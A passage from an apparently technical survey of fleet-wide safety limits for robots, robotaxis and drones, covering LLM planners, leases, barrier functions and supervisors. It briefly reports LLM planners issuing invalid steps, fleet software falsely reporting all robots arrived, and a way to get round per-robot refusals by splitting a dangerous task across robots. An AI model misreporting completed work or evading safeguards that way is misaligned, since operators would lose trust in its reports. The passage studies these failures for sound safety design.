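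Language models are also poorly suited to tracking a total. According to *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), they write a plan as a sequence and do not inherently simulate how each step changes the state of the world. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, found that recognising a dangerous action does not necessarily carry over to making safe long plans.

### Does the planner obey rules it has been told?

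Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, separated the information given to a planner from the rules the system enforces. They tested two crews, a simulated drone with a wheeled rover and a humanoid with a four-legged carrier, in 20 scenarios each, eight of them with a deliberate fault. When the rules were only in the model's instructions, 23% of the steps sent to the first crew were invalid, as were 26% of those sent to the second. A conventional program that checked each step just before execution reduced both figures to zero. In a comparison using identical plans for the second crew, adding this program reduced invalid steps from 9 of 35 to none.

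Most of the faults, such as an unavailable robot or a destination outside the permitted area, concerned one robot at a time. The clearest joint rule was that the carrier may not leave before the humanoid has loaded it. Such a condition belongs to the shared workflow, not to either robot's skills. The second crew's 20 scenarios used simulated stand-ins for the robots, and the real robots performed only two trials. The zeros also come from small samples, so the true rate could be as high as 8% to 10%.

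Better information sometimes made the planner's mistakes harder to spot. When asked to take a cube to a rooftop helipad that was not on its map, the planner with the full list of places sent it to a valid drop-off point instead. That trip would be within a robot's envelope, but the cube would end up somewhere nobody had asked for. Several such deliveries could fill a place whose capacity nobody had checked.

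Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, looked for errors of this kind in the logs of 20 simulated robots. In 3 of 13 runs with a language model, the plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had one, and in two more, the software had removed such an assignment. Both assignments were valid under the plan format. In a separate session, an operator asked for robots in a column and got one, but a repeated request lined them up side by side, 4.5 m from first to last, which would block most corridors. The plan passed its format checks, and the robots took up the formation before the route planner rejected their next move.

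In another run, the software reported that all robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point, because a revision of the plan had removed that robot from the list the report covered. An operator relying on such a report could believe that a corridor was clear when it was not. Tuzov and colleagues replaced two incomplete runs with successful repeats after changing the software, so their 13 runs show what can go wrong but not how often.

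A second language model can also act as the checker. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 40 simulated tasks, 30 of which needed two or three robots. Another language model counted safety violations against 15 criteria. With the safety planner, violations were 47% lower for GPT-4o, at about 18 per task, and 77.5% lower for DeepSeek-r1, at about 8. Both percentages seem to use GPT-4o without the safety planner as the baseline, so the larger one combines the effect of the method with that of a stronger model. A language model's count is also weaker evidence than a fixed rule, since the judge may miss the same hazards as the planner.

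When each robot has its own language model, an outside check is more necessary because no model has access to every plan. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026), a geometric program predicts where two robots' routes would come too close and sends the time and place of the conflict back to one of the models. Two simulated vehicles had to stay 7 m apart while visiting up to nine points each, and avoiding conflicts became harder as the number of points grew. The program compares only the robots' paths, so it would detect two robots on a collision course but not the objects they leave behind.

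Newer models have replaced many of those in these experiments, so the reported failure rates may be too high for current models. But among the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, larger models were much better at planning and only slightly better at recognizing danger. A more capable planner may therefore complete more joint tasks, including dangerous ones. Someone who intends harm could also divide a dangerous task among several robots, because robots that judge only their own part may carry out a task that they would refuse as a whole.

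### Two companies in one storeroom

Even a perfect planner counts only what its own robots have moved. Suppose two companies share the storeroom, and both follow a load sheet that limits the bay to seven of these pallets. Each fleet manager counts its own pallets correctly and stops at seven. The floor then carries fourteen, which is 183% of its design load and beyond the usual structural margin.

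VDA 5050 does not help here, because it does not cover messages between two fleet managers. A robot may register another company's pallet as an obstacle, but it cannot tell how heavy the pallet is or how long it will stay there, and the robot may not be allowed to move it. If a cleaning robot finds another company's bed frame in front of a fire door, its limits may require it to leave the frame there. The remedy would be a shared record of the space, which a later section covers.

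There seems to be no recorded case of robots, from one company or several, overloading a floor or closing off a room in this way. The floor example is a calculation, the termite-inspired builders have been demonstrated in a laboratory, and nearly all the results on joint plans come from simulation.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Robots also rearrange a space when they stand still. Suppose a restaurant's delivery robots, each 0.6 m wide and 0.7 m long, wait in a row along the kerb of a pavement 2 m wide. They leave 1.4 m, enough for one wheelchair but not for two to pass, which takes at least 1.5 m. If there is only one robot, one wheelchair user can wait briefly while the other gets past it. Eight robots with gaps of 0.3 m each leave the same 1.4 m, but together they make a narrow stretch nearly 8 m long, and if two wheelchair users meet in the middle, one of them has to reverse.

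Few studies have measured the effect on pedestrians. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) used data collected by delivery robots and found that people walked more slowly where the pavement was crowded, uneven or effectively narrower. That fits the example, but the study reports correlations and does not isolate the robots' effect on the flow. The robot's own speed was the strongest predictor of walking speed, probably because the same crowd slows both.

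*Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) simulated robots among pedestrians in central Stockholm, using pedestrian counts from 2017. It aimed to find good routes for the robots and did not set out to measure how much they delay people on foot. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports that research in its field consists mostly of online surveys, analyses of YouTube videos and controlled experiments, with only a few recent studies on real streets. A video or a short trial usually shows how people react to one robot. Researchers would need counts from the same pavement with no robots, one robot and many to find the number at which robots start to push people into the road.

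## Limits set on the whole fleet

A fleet-level limit is a bound on a quantity added up over many robots. One example is the number of delivery robots that a pavement can hold before people step into the road. Nearly every hazard described so far has such a quantity. The values in the table come from earlier examples, such as the hospital corridor and the depot with 500 cars, and only show the scale.

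| Quantity to limit | Hazard | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in one street or corridor | Blocked road or exit | One stopped carrier at any point of a 2.4 m corridor |
| Stopped robots in an area | Fire engines and ambulances cut off | Well below 13 cars per kilometre per lane |
| Arrivals per minute | Queue in a dead end or at a lift | One a minute |
| Total power, and how fast it rises | Overloaded feeder | 7.5 MW |
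| Reconnections per second | Server that stays overloaded | 20 |
| Vehicles per available remote operator | Cars waiting in traffic for an answer | Fewer than 8 during a blackout |
| Total weight on a floor | Overloaded structure | 60 kN |
| Robots and objects in areas that must stay clear | Obstructed exits, hydrants and sprinklers | None |

The limit in the last row is the easiest to apply, because a robot with an accurate map can check a limit of zero by itself. The other limits need a count that includes robots and loads still on their way.

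Nobody can directly enforce a limit on stopped robots, since a car with failed steering cannot move when ordered to. The operator can only limit how many cars are in the area. If the area can tolerate 20 stopped cars and one fault could stop the whole fleet, no more than 20 cars should be there. If the fleet consists of two halves that share neither software nor a network, there is room for 20 from each half, because a single fault would stop only one half. A regulator can write a cap on total fleet size into a permit, but this is much cruder, because fifty cars in one dead end are a hazard even if a thousand spread over a city may be harmless.

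### Fixed shares

A robot cannot obey a rule such as "the site must stay below 2 MW", because it controls only its own charger. The simplest solution is to divide the limit among the robots. If 100 robots share 2 MW, each may draw up to 20 kW, and the total can never exceed the limit. The robots don't need to communicate, since each one's share becomes part of its own safety envelope.

Giving each robot a fixed, equal share of a fleet limit also wastes capacity. A robot that charges alone at night still gets only 20 kW, 1% of the site's supply, so it needs two and a half hours to take on 50 kWh. A 100 kW charger could deliver that in half an hour. Some quantities cannot be divided at all. If a street has room for five cars and the fleet has 100, each car's share is a twentieth of a car, so the operator would have to reserve the street for five particular cars.

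A mixed scheme leaves less power unused. The site could guarantee each robot 5 kW, which takes 500 kW, and lend out the other 1,500 kW on demand. Ten robots charging together could then draw up to 155 kW each if their chargers allow it, and 100 robots would get 20 kW each as before. A robot that loses its connection goes back to 5 kW when its loan runs out. The site stays within 2 MW as long as the fleet manager does not lend the same power again before then.

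### How a corridor lease works

Computer engineers call such a loan a lease. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, defines it as a lock that belongs to its holder for a limited time and then expires automatically. If the holder crashes, the others don't have to wait for it forever. For a corridor with room for K robots, leases could work as follows:

1. The robot requests a lease while it is still far enough from the entrance to stop outside.
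2. The fleet manager counts the places it has already given out. If fewer than K are taken, it marks one as taken and sends a grant with a duration. Otherwise it puts the robot in a queue.
3. The robot enters only if it has the grant and enough time left on it to get out again.
4. While it is inside, the robot regularly asks the fleet manager to renew the lease.
5. If no renewal arrives, the robot starts to leave when the time left is just enough to do so.
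6. Once outside, the robot reports that it has left, and the fleet manager frees the place.

Let T be the longest time the robot could need to leave from any point in the corridor, and let δ be the longest delay between a request and its answer. The lease must last longer than T + δ, or the robot could enter and lose its permission before getting out. If T is 60 seconds and δ is 2 seconds, the lease must last longer than 62 seconds. A robot that works in the corridor needs a longer lease, because the answer to each renewal request must arrive before the robot has to start leaving. If it requests a renewal every R seconds, the lease must last at least T + R + δ, or 72 seconds if R is 10. Each lost message that the system should tolerate adds another 10 seconds.

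The two sides must also agree on when the lease ends, even though their clocks may differ. In Trencséni's protocol, the holder starts its timer when it sends the request, and the granter starts its own later, when it accepts, so a slow network can only shorten the holder's time. If each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow, the granter must multiply its wait by 1.01/0.99, from 72 seconds to about 73.5. *T-Lease* (2021) corrects for this drift by lengthening the granter's period and shortening the holder's.

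Restarts and late messages cause subtler errors. A fleet manager that restarts without its list of leases must refuse all requests until every old lease has expired, or it may assign an occupied place to another robot. Under the VDA 5050 specification, robots report their state at least every 30 seconds, including the permissions they hold, so the manager could rebuild most of its list quickly. But the rebuilt list would omit disconnected robots, which are the most important ones to include.

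Trencséni used software that searches the possible orders of messages and crashes, and found errors in the protocol's original 2012 version. He also shows that a granter must not cancel a lease just because the holder's name matches. If a robot leaves a corridor and returns with a new lease before the report of its first departure arrives, a manager that checks only the robot's name would free its place while the robot is inside. Each lease therefore needs a number that is never reused. VDA numbers each request but allows robots to reuse numbers after a restart, which could bring the problem back if an old message arrives late enough.

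When a program crashes, another can safely take over once its lease expires, but a robot with a dead motor still blocks the corridor after its lease expires. The fleet manager must therefore keep the place marked as taken until the robot or a sensor confirms that it is empty. VDA has a similar rule for permissions that the manager withdraws early, which count as granted until the robot acknowledges the withdrawal. K must also be low enough that the corridor remains usable even if every robot inside breaks down.

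### Why an expired lease must mean "leave"

VDA 5050 offers most of what this procedure needs. An engineer can mark part of the map as a release zone, which robots may enter only with permission from fleet control, and the permission can have an expiry time. The engineer can also choose whether a robot that loses its permission inside the zone stops, continues on its path or evacuates the zone. By default, the robot stops and reports an error.

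That default could cause the hazard that the limit was meant to prevent. If the network fails for two minutes and the leases last 72 seconds, every robot in every leased corridor stops where it is. Robots already in a corridor also stop if fleet control marks it as blocked to keep it clear during a fire, because VDA requires a robot inside a blocked zone to stop there. Those robots would stay until someone moved them.

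Stopping makes sense because a robot that keeps moving without permission might collide with another robot to which fleet control has already given the space. The rule on lease length removes this conflict, because the robot leaves during the last 60 seconds of a lease that is still valid, before any other robot can have received its place. Engineers should therefore choose evacuation for every zone on an escape route and make the robots start leaving early enough. Continuing is less reliable, since a robot whose order ends inside the zone will wait there for a new one.

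A robot leaving a corridor also needs somewhere to go. If ten robots leave their corridors for the same lobby, they may fill it. Two robots can also deadlock if one holds a place in the corridor, the other holds a place in the lobby, and each is waiting for the other's place. The fleet manager can avoid both problems by granting a corridor lease only if it also reserves the robot a place at the end of the corridor.

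What a robot should do when its permission expires depends on the resource. For power, it can cut its use to its guaranteed share. A robotaxi whose permission for a crowded district expires should take no new bookings there, finish its trip or drop off its passenger nearby, and then drive out.

### One barrier for all the robots' commands

A limit can also work continuously, as a control barrier function on the whole fleet. The earlier barrier kept one robot's distance from a person above zero. A joint barrier H depends on the states of all the robots, x₁ to x_N, and the fleet is within its limit as long as H ≥ 0. If each robot controls how fast its own state changes, uᵢ, the rule becomes

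Σᵢ (∂H/∂xᵢ) · uᵢ ≥ −α·H

This is one inequality for all the commands together. For the 2 MW site, H is 2,000 kW minus the total power, and uᵢ is how fast robot i increases its draw. The total may then rise by at most α × (2,000 − total) kW per second. With α at 0.1 per second, a site drawing 1,500 kW may add 50 kW per second, and one drawing 1,900 kW may add only 10. One robot may increase its draw faster if another reduces its own, which fixed shares would not allow. The inequality limits both the total load and how quickly it rises.

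Most work on joint barriers concerns collisions. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, gave each pair of robots a rule on how fast they may approach each other:

closing speed ≤ √(2 (aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D))

Here d is the distance between the two robots, D is the minimum distance, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the strongest accelerations they can produce. If they brake together as hard as they can, they stop before they are closer than D. For a small robot that can brake at 2 m/s² and a heavy one that can brake at 0.5 m/s², the limit is about 2.2 m/s when d is 1 m greater than D.

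In the centralised solution, one computer acts as the safety filter for all the robots. It enforces every pair's rule and every acceleration limit while minimising the sum of the squared differences between the requested commands and the ones it issues. The computer needs the state of every robot, and the number of pairs grows from 6 with four robots to 4,950 with 100.

In the distributed solution, the two robots in a pair split their inequality in proportion to how hard they can brake. The small robot takes 80% and the heavy one 20%. If each satisfies its share, the shares add up to the original inequality, so the pair is safe without a central computer. A robot can also ignore any other that is too far away to reach it. In one version, a robot that does not know how hard its neighbour can brake starts with a cautious guess and raises it when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder.

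Wang and colleagues tested the method with three small robots and one large one, which had to swap places across a rectangle while cameras tracked their positions. The small robots turned aside and the large one kept going, as intended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robots with conflicting goals sometimes deadlock, and that in a crowd the constraints can contradict one another and leave no permitted command.

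Pairwise rules can fail even when every pair obeys them. Suppose three robots in a narrow aisle can each accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and their centres must stay at least 1 m apart. The middle robot stands still while the others approach it from both sides at 1.6 m/s, each 2 m away. The pairwise rule permits up to 2 m/s at this distance because it assumes the middle robot will back away. The outer robots also obey the rule between themselves, since they approach each other at 3.2 m/s and the limit is 3.5 m/s. But the middle robot cannot back away from both, and each outer robot needs 1.28 m to stop and has only 1 m, so at least one pair will come closer than 1 m whatever the robots do. A joint condition on all three would have limited the outer robots to 1.4 m/s.

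Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* that such states exist once three robots interact. The paper is mainly about teams of different machines, and its safety filter uses a formal catalogue of robot types, loads and safety rules to work out which rules apply to a new type, such as a heavier drone. In a simulated warehouse, a filter written only for the original types violated safety in 89% to 100% of the episodes that included new ones. With the catalogue, the rate was 20% to 70%, and every remaining violation followed a conflict between rules that the robot could have met one at a time. The simulated people ignored the robots, which makes the test harsher than most workplaces, but those rates are still far too high to rely on the filter alone. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation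 for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) addresses these conflicts by checking whether the robots can meet all the constraints at once, including constraints on three or more robots.

### Counting robots with a barrier

A street limit caps the number of robots in a street, whichever robots they are. *Control Barrier Functions for Counting Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mitsos, Haesaert and Liu, 2026) develops a barrier for the opposite requirement, that at least m of M robots stay in a region. The same mathematics should work for a cap, because "at most 5 of 100 cars in the street" means the same as "at least 95 of 100 cars outside it".

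Each robot gets a number that is zero or more when it meets the condition and negative when it does not. If at least m robots meet it, the m-th largest number is zero or more. A different robot can supply that number when the order changes, so the method replaces it with a smooth estimate that never exceeds it. In the paper's example, four robots have the values 0.8, 0.45, −0.2 and −0.4, and three must meet the condition. The third-largest value is −0.2, so the requirement fails. The estimate is −1.67 with heavy smoothing and −0.21 with very light smoothing. Too much smoothing makes the limit stricter than necessary, so a cap of five might work like a cap of three.

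Computing the estimate directly means listing every possible group of m robots, which already takes too long with 20. Mitsos and colleagues instead add the robots one at a time and reuse earlier results, which takes less than 10 milliseconds for 800 robots. The controller then chooses which robots change course, so nobody has to assign them in advance. In a simulation with 12 delivery drones, at least five stayed on standby until an aftershock, when the controller had to send six to the emergency.

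The method has two gaps when applied to a real street. It relies on a central computer that knows every robot's state, and its guarantee assumes the robots can accelerate without limit. A car halfway down a one-way street cannot leave on demand, so in practice the fleet manager would have to count cars before they turn into the street, as a lease does.

### Collective safety that covers only collisions

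Most recent research still defines safety for a group as the absence of collisions. Rosetti, Pichierri and colleagues (2026), in *MROPE*, call a team of drones "collectively safe" when each one keeps its distance from obstacles and from the others. Their drones can coordinate to pass through a tight space in single file, but ten drones hovering in front of a fire exit would also be collectively safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) has one type of constraint for lane boundaries and another for pairs of vehicles, and a hundred cars stopped in their lanes at a proper distance would satisfy both.

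Mathematically, a joint barrier can also cover power, weight or the number of cars, if someone writes down the function. But a suitable function is harder to find for many robots than for two. For this reason, *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), which concerns unmanned boats, combines pairwise functions.

Other methods are meant to enforce a joint condition without a central computer. In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each robot estimates the others' states and obeys a stricter version of the condition, which guarantees the original. The simulation includes agents outside the team's control, which on a shared site would be people and another company's robots. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*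 (2026) aims to keep a whole network safe without restricting each robot more than necessary. Both methods could in principle help manage shared power or space, although each robot would still depend on messages or estimates.

Barriers suit quantities that change within seconds and that robots can correct by moving differently. Leases work better for places, chargers and human helpers, where a robot needs to check availability before it arrives. A limit on objects, such as the pallets on a floor, instead requires a record of what is there.

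### Deliberate variety

Limits reduce how many robots can cause harm together. An operator can also make the robots less likely to all do the same thing at once, for example by staggering software updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

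A staged release can catch only defects that appear during the early stages. Suppose a new version makes a robotaxi stop at a certain kind of temporary traffic signal, and each car meets one on 1% of days. If 8 cars out of 800 run the version for a week, there is a 43% chance that at least one stops. With 40 cars, the chance is 94%. But if the defect appears only when the network fails, which happens once a year, the chance of seeing it in that week is about 2%, however many cars take part. An operator can find such defects by deliberately causing the event, for instance by disconnecting a few test cars from the network.

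Keeping half the fleet on the previous version until the next one is ready gives stronger protection, because a faulty version can stop only half the cars. But it leaves known faults in place longer. For example, a correction that makes cars give way to ambulances would reach half of them months late. Urgent corrections should therefore probably go out in stages of hours or days, with the permanent split used only for changes that improve comfort or speed.

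Robots can also be given different fallback choices. If eight disconnected robots each choose at random among eight refuges, they pick only about five different ones on average, so about three robots find their place taken. If each robot carries its own order of preference, with a different refuge at the top, all eight find a place, and the building's fire officer can see the list in advance. Random delays, such as those for charging and reconnecting, are more useful when nobody can draw up a list. Software often computes "random" numbers from a starting value, so each device needs a different one. If 500 chargers ran identical software with the same starting value, they would all wait equally long.

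Variety is a problem when people or other robots need to anticipate what a robot will do. Robots that stop in a corridor, for example, should all stop at the same wall, which also gives nurses and firefighters only one rule to learn. Robots should therefore follow the same rules for meeting and giving way, but vary their choices of the things they compete for, such as refuges, starting times and routes. A car that takes a slightly longer route to avoid crowding is just as predictable to a pedestrian.

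Differences between robots also make testing and investigation harder. Two software versions have to work with each other as well as alone. An investigator needs to know which version, refuge list and random delay each robot had at the time, so the robots should record all three.

### Choosing the number

A simple model shows what is involved in deciding whether five cars in a street is the right limit. In the model, 30 robotaxis an hour come to pick up or drop off passengers on a two-lane, one-way block 200 m long. Each stays for four minutes, so without a limit there would be two cars on the block on average. For each limit, the middle column of the table gives the chance that the block closes if the number of cars is at the limit and they all stop at once, each in a random lane and position. This column uses the road-closure formula of Vivek and colleagues. The last column uses Erlang's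 loss formula, which telephone engineers developed to calculate how many callers find every line busy.

| Most cars allowed | Chance that the block closes if all stop | Cars turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 67% |
| 2 | 7% | 40% |
| 3 | 19% | 21% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 4% |
| 6 | 65% | 1% |

Lowering the limit from five to three cuts the chance of closure by more than half, but it turns away five times as many cars. Those passengers may only have to walk round the corner, which is a minor inconvenience for most people but a serious one for someone who cannot walk far. If the whole fleet stops about once in five years, the limit of three prevents at most about one closure of this block every 16 years, which hardly seems worth inconveniencing a fifth of the passengers every day.

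If 50 such blocks across a district are full when the fleet stops, about 25 close with a limit of five and about nine with a limit of three. The number of closed blocks determines whether a fire engine can get through, so limits chosen street by street tend to be too high. An operator would have to simulate the whole district, stop the cars in thousands of random combinations, and find the highest limit at which a fire engine still reaches every address in time in, say, 99% of the runs. Streets outside hospitals and fire stations should probably have a limit of one or zero, whatever the simulation shows.

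The result also depends on the assumption that cars stop at random positions. If they all reached the right-hand lane before stopping, the limit could be higher, but if they tended to stop at junctions, it would have to be lower.

Trials can check such assumptions. An operator could close a street at night, cut the connection to a group of its cars and have a fire engine drive through. In service, it could start with a low limit and raise it one car at a time. But trials cannot rule out rare blockages. If the fire engine gets through in all of 30 drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). The drills are more useful for measuring where cars stop and how long crews need to clear them, which the simulation can then use.

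Fleet limits also have to work in emergencies. In the earlier queueing model, 70 remote assistants could serve 537 cars without a queue if each moving car made 0.15 requests a minute, as during a blackout. At a normal day's rate of 0.01 requests a minute, they could serve 7,070. An operator that based its limit on normal days would therefore set it 13 times too high for a blackout. It could lower the limit in an emergency, but then thousands of cars would have to leave the road just as the traffic lights failed. The normal limit should be no higher than the number of cars the operator can park in the first few minutes plus the number it can serve during the emergency.

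The operator loses revenue on each booking it turns away because of a low limit, while other road users bear most of the harm from a high one. It therefore has a reason to set the limit too high, even if it runs its simulations honestly, and to raise it on the busiest evenings, when blocked streets do the most damage.

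## Independent supervisors of a whole fleet

An operator that means to keep a fleet limit can still exceed it if its fleet manager miscounts the cars in a street. An independent supervisor is a system or authority, separate from the fleet manager and its models, that observes the whole fleet and can restrict it.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs the position and state of every robot, including disconnected ones and those of other companies. It also needs a model of the shared space that includes the width of each corridor, the areas that must stay clear and the capacity of the power supply. The robots or their fleet managers must obey its restrictions. The supervisor must be separate enough from the fleet manager that one error does not affect both.

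Keeping the supervisor separate from the systems it checks is the hardest requirement to meet. A supervisor that relied on the fleet manager's own list would have repeated the false report of arrival that Tuzov and colleagues found, but one that counted the robots' own position messages would have detected the error. If a wrong map shifts those positions too, only an outside sensor, such as a camera at the door, would help. A supervisor built on the planner's language model may miss the same dangers as the planner, and one that shares the fleet manager's mobile network will lose contact with the robots when the manager does.

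The supervisor should also do as little as possible. If it can only forbid actions, such as entering a street or drawing more power, engineers can keep it small enough to check thoroughly.

### One cycle at a loading bay

Suppose a hospital's loading bay has room for five robots. Four are inside, and one of them, D, should leave in 20 seconds. Robots A, B and C will arrive in 15, 25 and 40 seconds. The supervisor repeats this cycle every second:

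1. It collects every robot's position and status, and checks the total against a counter at the door.
2. It predicts how many robots the bay will hold. If all goes to plan, that is five after 15 seconds, four after 20, five after 25 and six after 40. If D breaks down, it is six after 25 seconds and seven after 40.
3. It compares both forecasts with the limit of five. C is one too many in either case, and B is too if D breaks down.
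4. It lets A enter and orders B and C to wait outside until it releases them.
5. It checks that B and C slow down. When the door counter registers D's departure, it releases B.

The supervisor must order the robot to brake early enough for it to stop before the entrance. If a robot travels at 1.5 m/s and up to three seconds pass between a measurement and the start of braking, it covers up to 4.5 m in that time. Braking at 0.5 m/s² takes another 2.25 m, so the supervisor must act while the robot is at least 7 m from the entrance.

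An acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived. If B keeps moving, the supervisor needs another way to intervene, such as locking the door or calling staff. Aviation has a similar last step, last-moment collision avoidance. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) describes it as the third layer of conflict management, after scheduling before departure and separation in flight. The separation layer includes monitoring whether the aircraft carry out the agreed solution.

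### Four places to put a supervisor

| Design | Information it receives | What it may order | Results in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second system inside the operator | Everything about one fleet | Whatever the operator permits | No published trial known |
| Site-wide coordinator | Connected robots, doors and lifts | Routes and waiting, if the robots accept them | Small trials |
| Regional service for several operators | Flight plans and reported departures from them | Refusal or change of a plan | Thousands of drone flights |
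| Public authority | All operators' plans, and the capacity of the space | Delays, diversions and closures | Decades in aviation |

A separate supervisor run by the operator has the best data, including battery levels, software versions and the queue for remote assistance. It could stop bookings in a district, hold cars at the depot or halt a software release. Waymo's internal alert for surges in requests is a partial example, since it warns staff but does not restrict cars. Such a supervisor can also check whether a trip is possible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time checks concern one vehicle's immediate safety. Its method tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Such a check might have kept cars with low batteries out of the Presidio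 on 4 July. But an internal supervisor cannot count competitors' cars, and managers who want the revenue can switch it off.

A site-wide coordinator such as Open-RMF connects robots from several makers. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes a warehouse in which each fleet has an adapter, a program that translates between the maker's software and Open-RMF's core. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) lists task auctions, traffic coordination and scheduling among its functions. Open-RMF's authority varies by fleet because some robots accept new routes, others only pause and resume, and some only report their position. It is also a weak independent check, because an error in its map would affect both the traffic plan and any test of that plan. It does not manage network load either, and *SFG-ROS* (2026)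 points out that it does not resolve the bursts of messages that arise when many robots search for one another. Open-RMF's published field results come from small trials such as the one at the Tampines library.

The VDA 5050 interface makes an independent check easier to add. Robots send their status through a message relay that other programs can read, so a site owner could add an observer without changing the robots. An engineer could also place the observer between fleet control and the robots, so that it passes on only orders within the site's limits. A robot that receives no further order stops at the end of the stretch of route released to it, so no stretch should end in front of an exit.

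### Drone traffic management

Drones that fly beyond their operators' sight need to avoid other companies' drones. In the American system, UTM (unmanned traffic management), several private service suppliers exchange flight plans under shared protocols, as *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) describes, and none of them controls the whole airspace.

An operator files its plan as a chain of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led study, explains the rules in the standard ASTM F3548-21. The drone should typically stay inside its blocks at least 95% of the time. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks share a point in space and overlap in time. For example, if one drone has a block over a park from 14:00 to 14:05, another drone due to cross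 it at 14:04 must leave later or fly around it.

The conflict check fails when a drone leaves its plan, because the other drones are then avoiding the wrong place. Conformance monitoring detects the departure, and another service adds blocks of airspace where the stray drone may go, so that the others can avoid them.

Xue and colleagues calculated how often drones may stray before the conflict check alone becomes inadequate. They assumed a collision probability of one in 10,000 without coordination and a target of one in ten million. With ten flights an hour, their formula allows about one flight in 45,000 to stray, and with 100 flights, one in five million. The formula is probably too strict because it treats every pair of flights as a separate chance of failure, but one stray drone affects all its pairs at once. Counting each flight once raises the limits to one in 5,000 and one in 50,000.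 Either way, drones that are reliable enough for a quiet area may not be reliable enough for a busy one.

Europe's equivalent is U-space. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes a conflict check when an operator applies for flight authorisation, alerts during the flight, and collision avoidance by onboard sensors as the last resort. *Coordinating Cooperative Perception in Urban Air Mobility for Enhanced Environmental Awareness* (2024) describes U-space as centrally managed and gives expected dates of 2027 for automatic conflict resolution and 2035 for full automation. However, the EU's 2021 regulation allows several competing providers in one airspace, and national authorities decide for each airspace whether conformance monitoring is compulsory.

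The best field result comes from two delivery companies near Dallas, Flytrex and Wing. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reports that they made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace in January and February 2026. Both flew on 30 of the 31 active days, and Flytrex says there were no conflicts. That is encouraging, but the true conflict rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 flights (at 95% confidence). The result would also be more informative with a count of the plans the system had to change.

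The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires suppliers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test program, according to its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*. A proposed rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight would also cover traffic management services, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version was still under review in early December 2026, with a legal deadline of 7 December.

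Drone traffic services can refuse a flight plan, but they do not fly the drones. They check only whether blocks of airspace overlap, not how many drones gather in one place. A similar service for robotaxis would have to add a limit on the number of cars in an area, for example by letting companies book a space on a street for a few minutes.

### Air traffic flow control

Public authorities already limit total air traffic. Before controllers deal with individual aircraft, a flow control office compares the planned traffic with the capacity of airports and airspace. The FAA does this from a command centre in Virginia, and Eurocontrol does it for Europe from Brussels. If fog halves the number of landings an airport can handle, the office holds aircraft at their departure airports. In Europe, each held aircraft gets a take-off slot that runs from five minutes before a calculated time to ten minutes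 after it. A plane waiting on the ground burns little fuel and doesn't add to the queue above its destination.

The same method would work for the concert hall where several companies each send 40 cars. If the streets can take 60 cars and three companies want to send them, an authority could give each company 20 places and let it choose which cars to send. The authority would need to know the planned arrivals, but not who the passengers are or how the driving software works.

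Nobody appears to run a slot system for robotaxis. San Francisco's Fleet Week boundary allowed no robotaxis in a whole area, and California's emergency zones let officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Both are less precise than a slot system, but officials can apply them without forecasting arrivals.

### Overriding a learned policy

Fleet managers increasingly use learned software, which nobody can verify completely. Feng and colleagues describe one safeguard, called run-time assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). *GURU* (2026) applies this across a hierarchy in which learned agents make proposals, verified algorithms serve as the dependable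 tier, and a rules engine decides between them.

For a fleet, the learned dispatcher could be the high-performance controller, and the safe controller might accept no new bookings and let each car finish its trip. The monitor would have to switch to the safe controller while the cars still had room to get out, because no controller can free them once they have blocked the street.

A shield is a related kind of supervisor that computes in advance which actions are safe in each situation and blocks the others. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested two types on simulated agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. One, the centralised shield, examines the actions of all agents together and, if the combination is unsafe, changes as few actions as possible. For example, if two agents in a corridor both tried to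 enter the single empty cell between them, it would let one advance and make the other wait.

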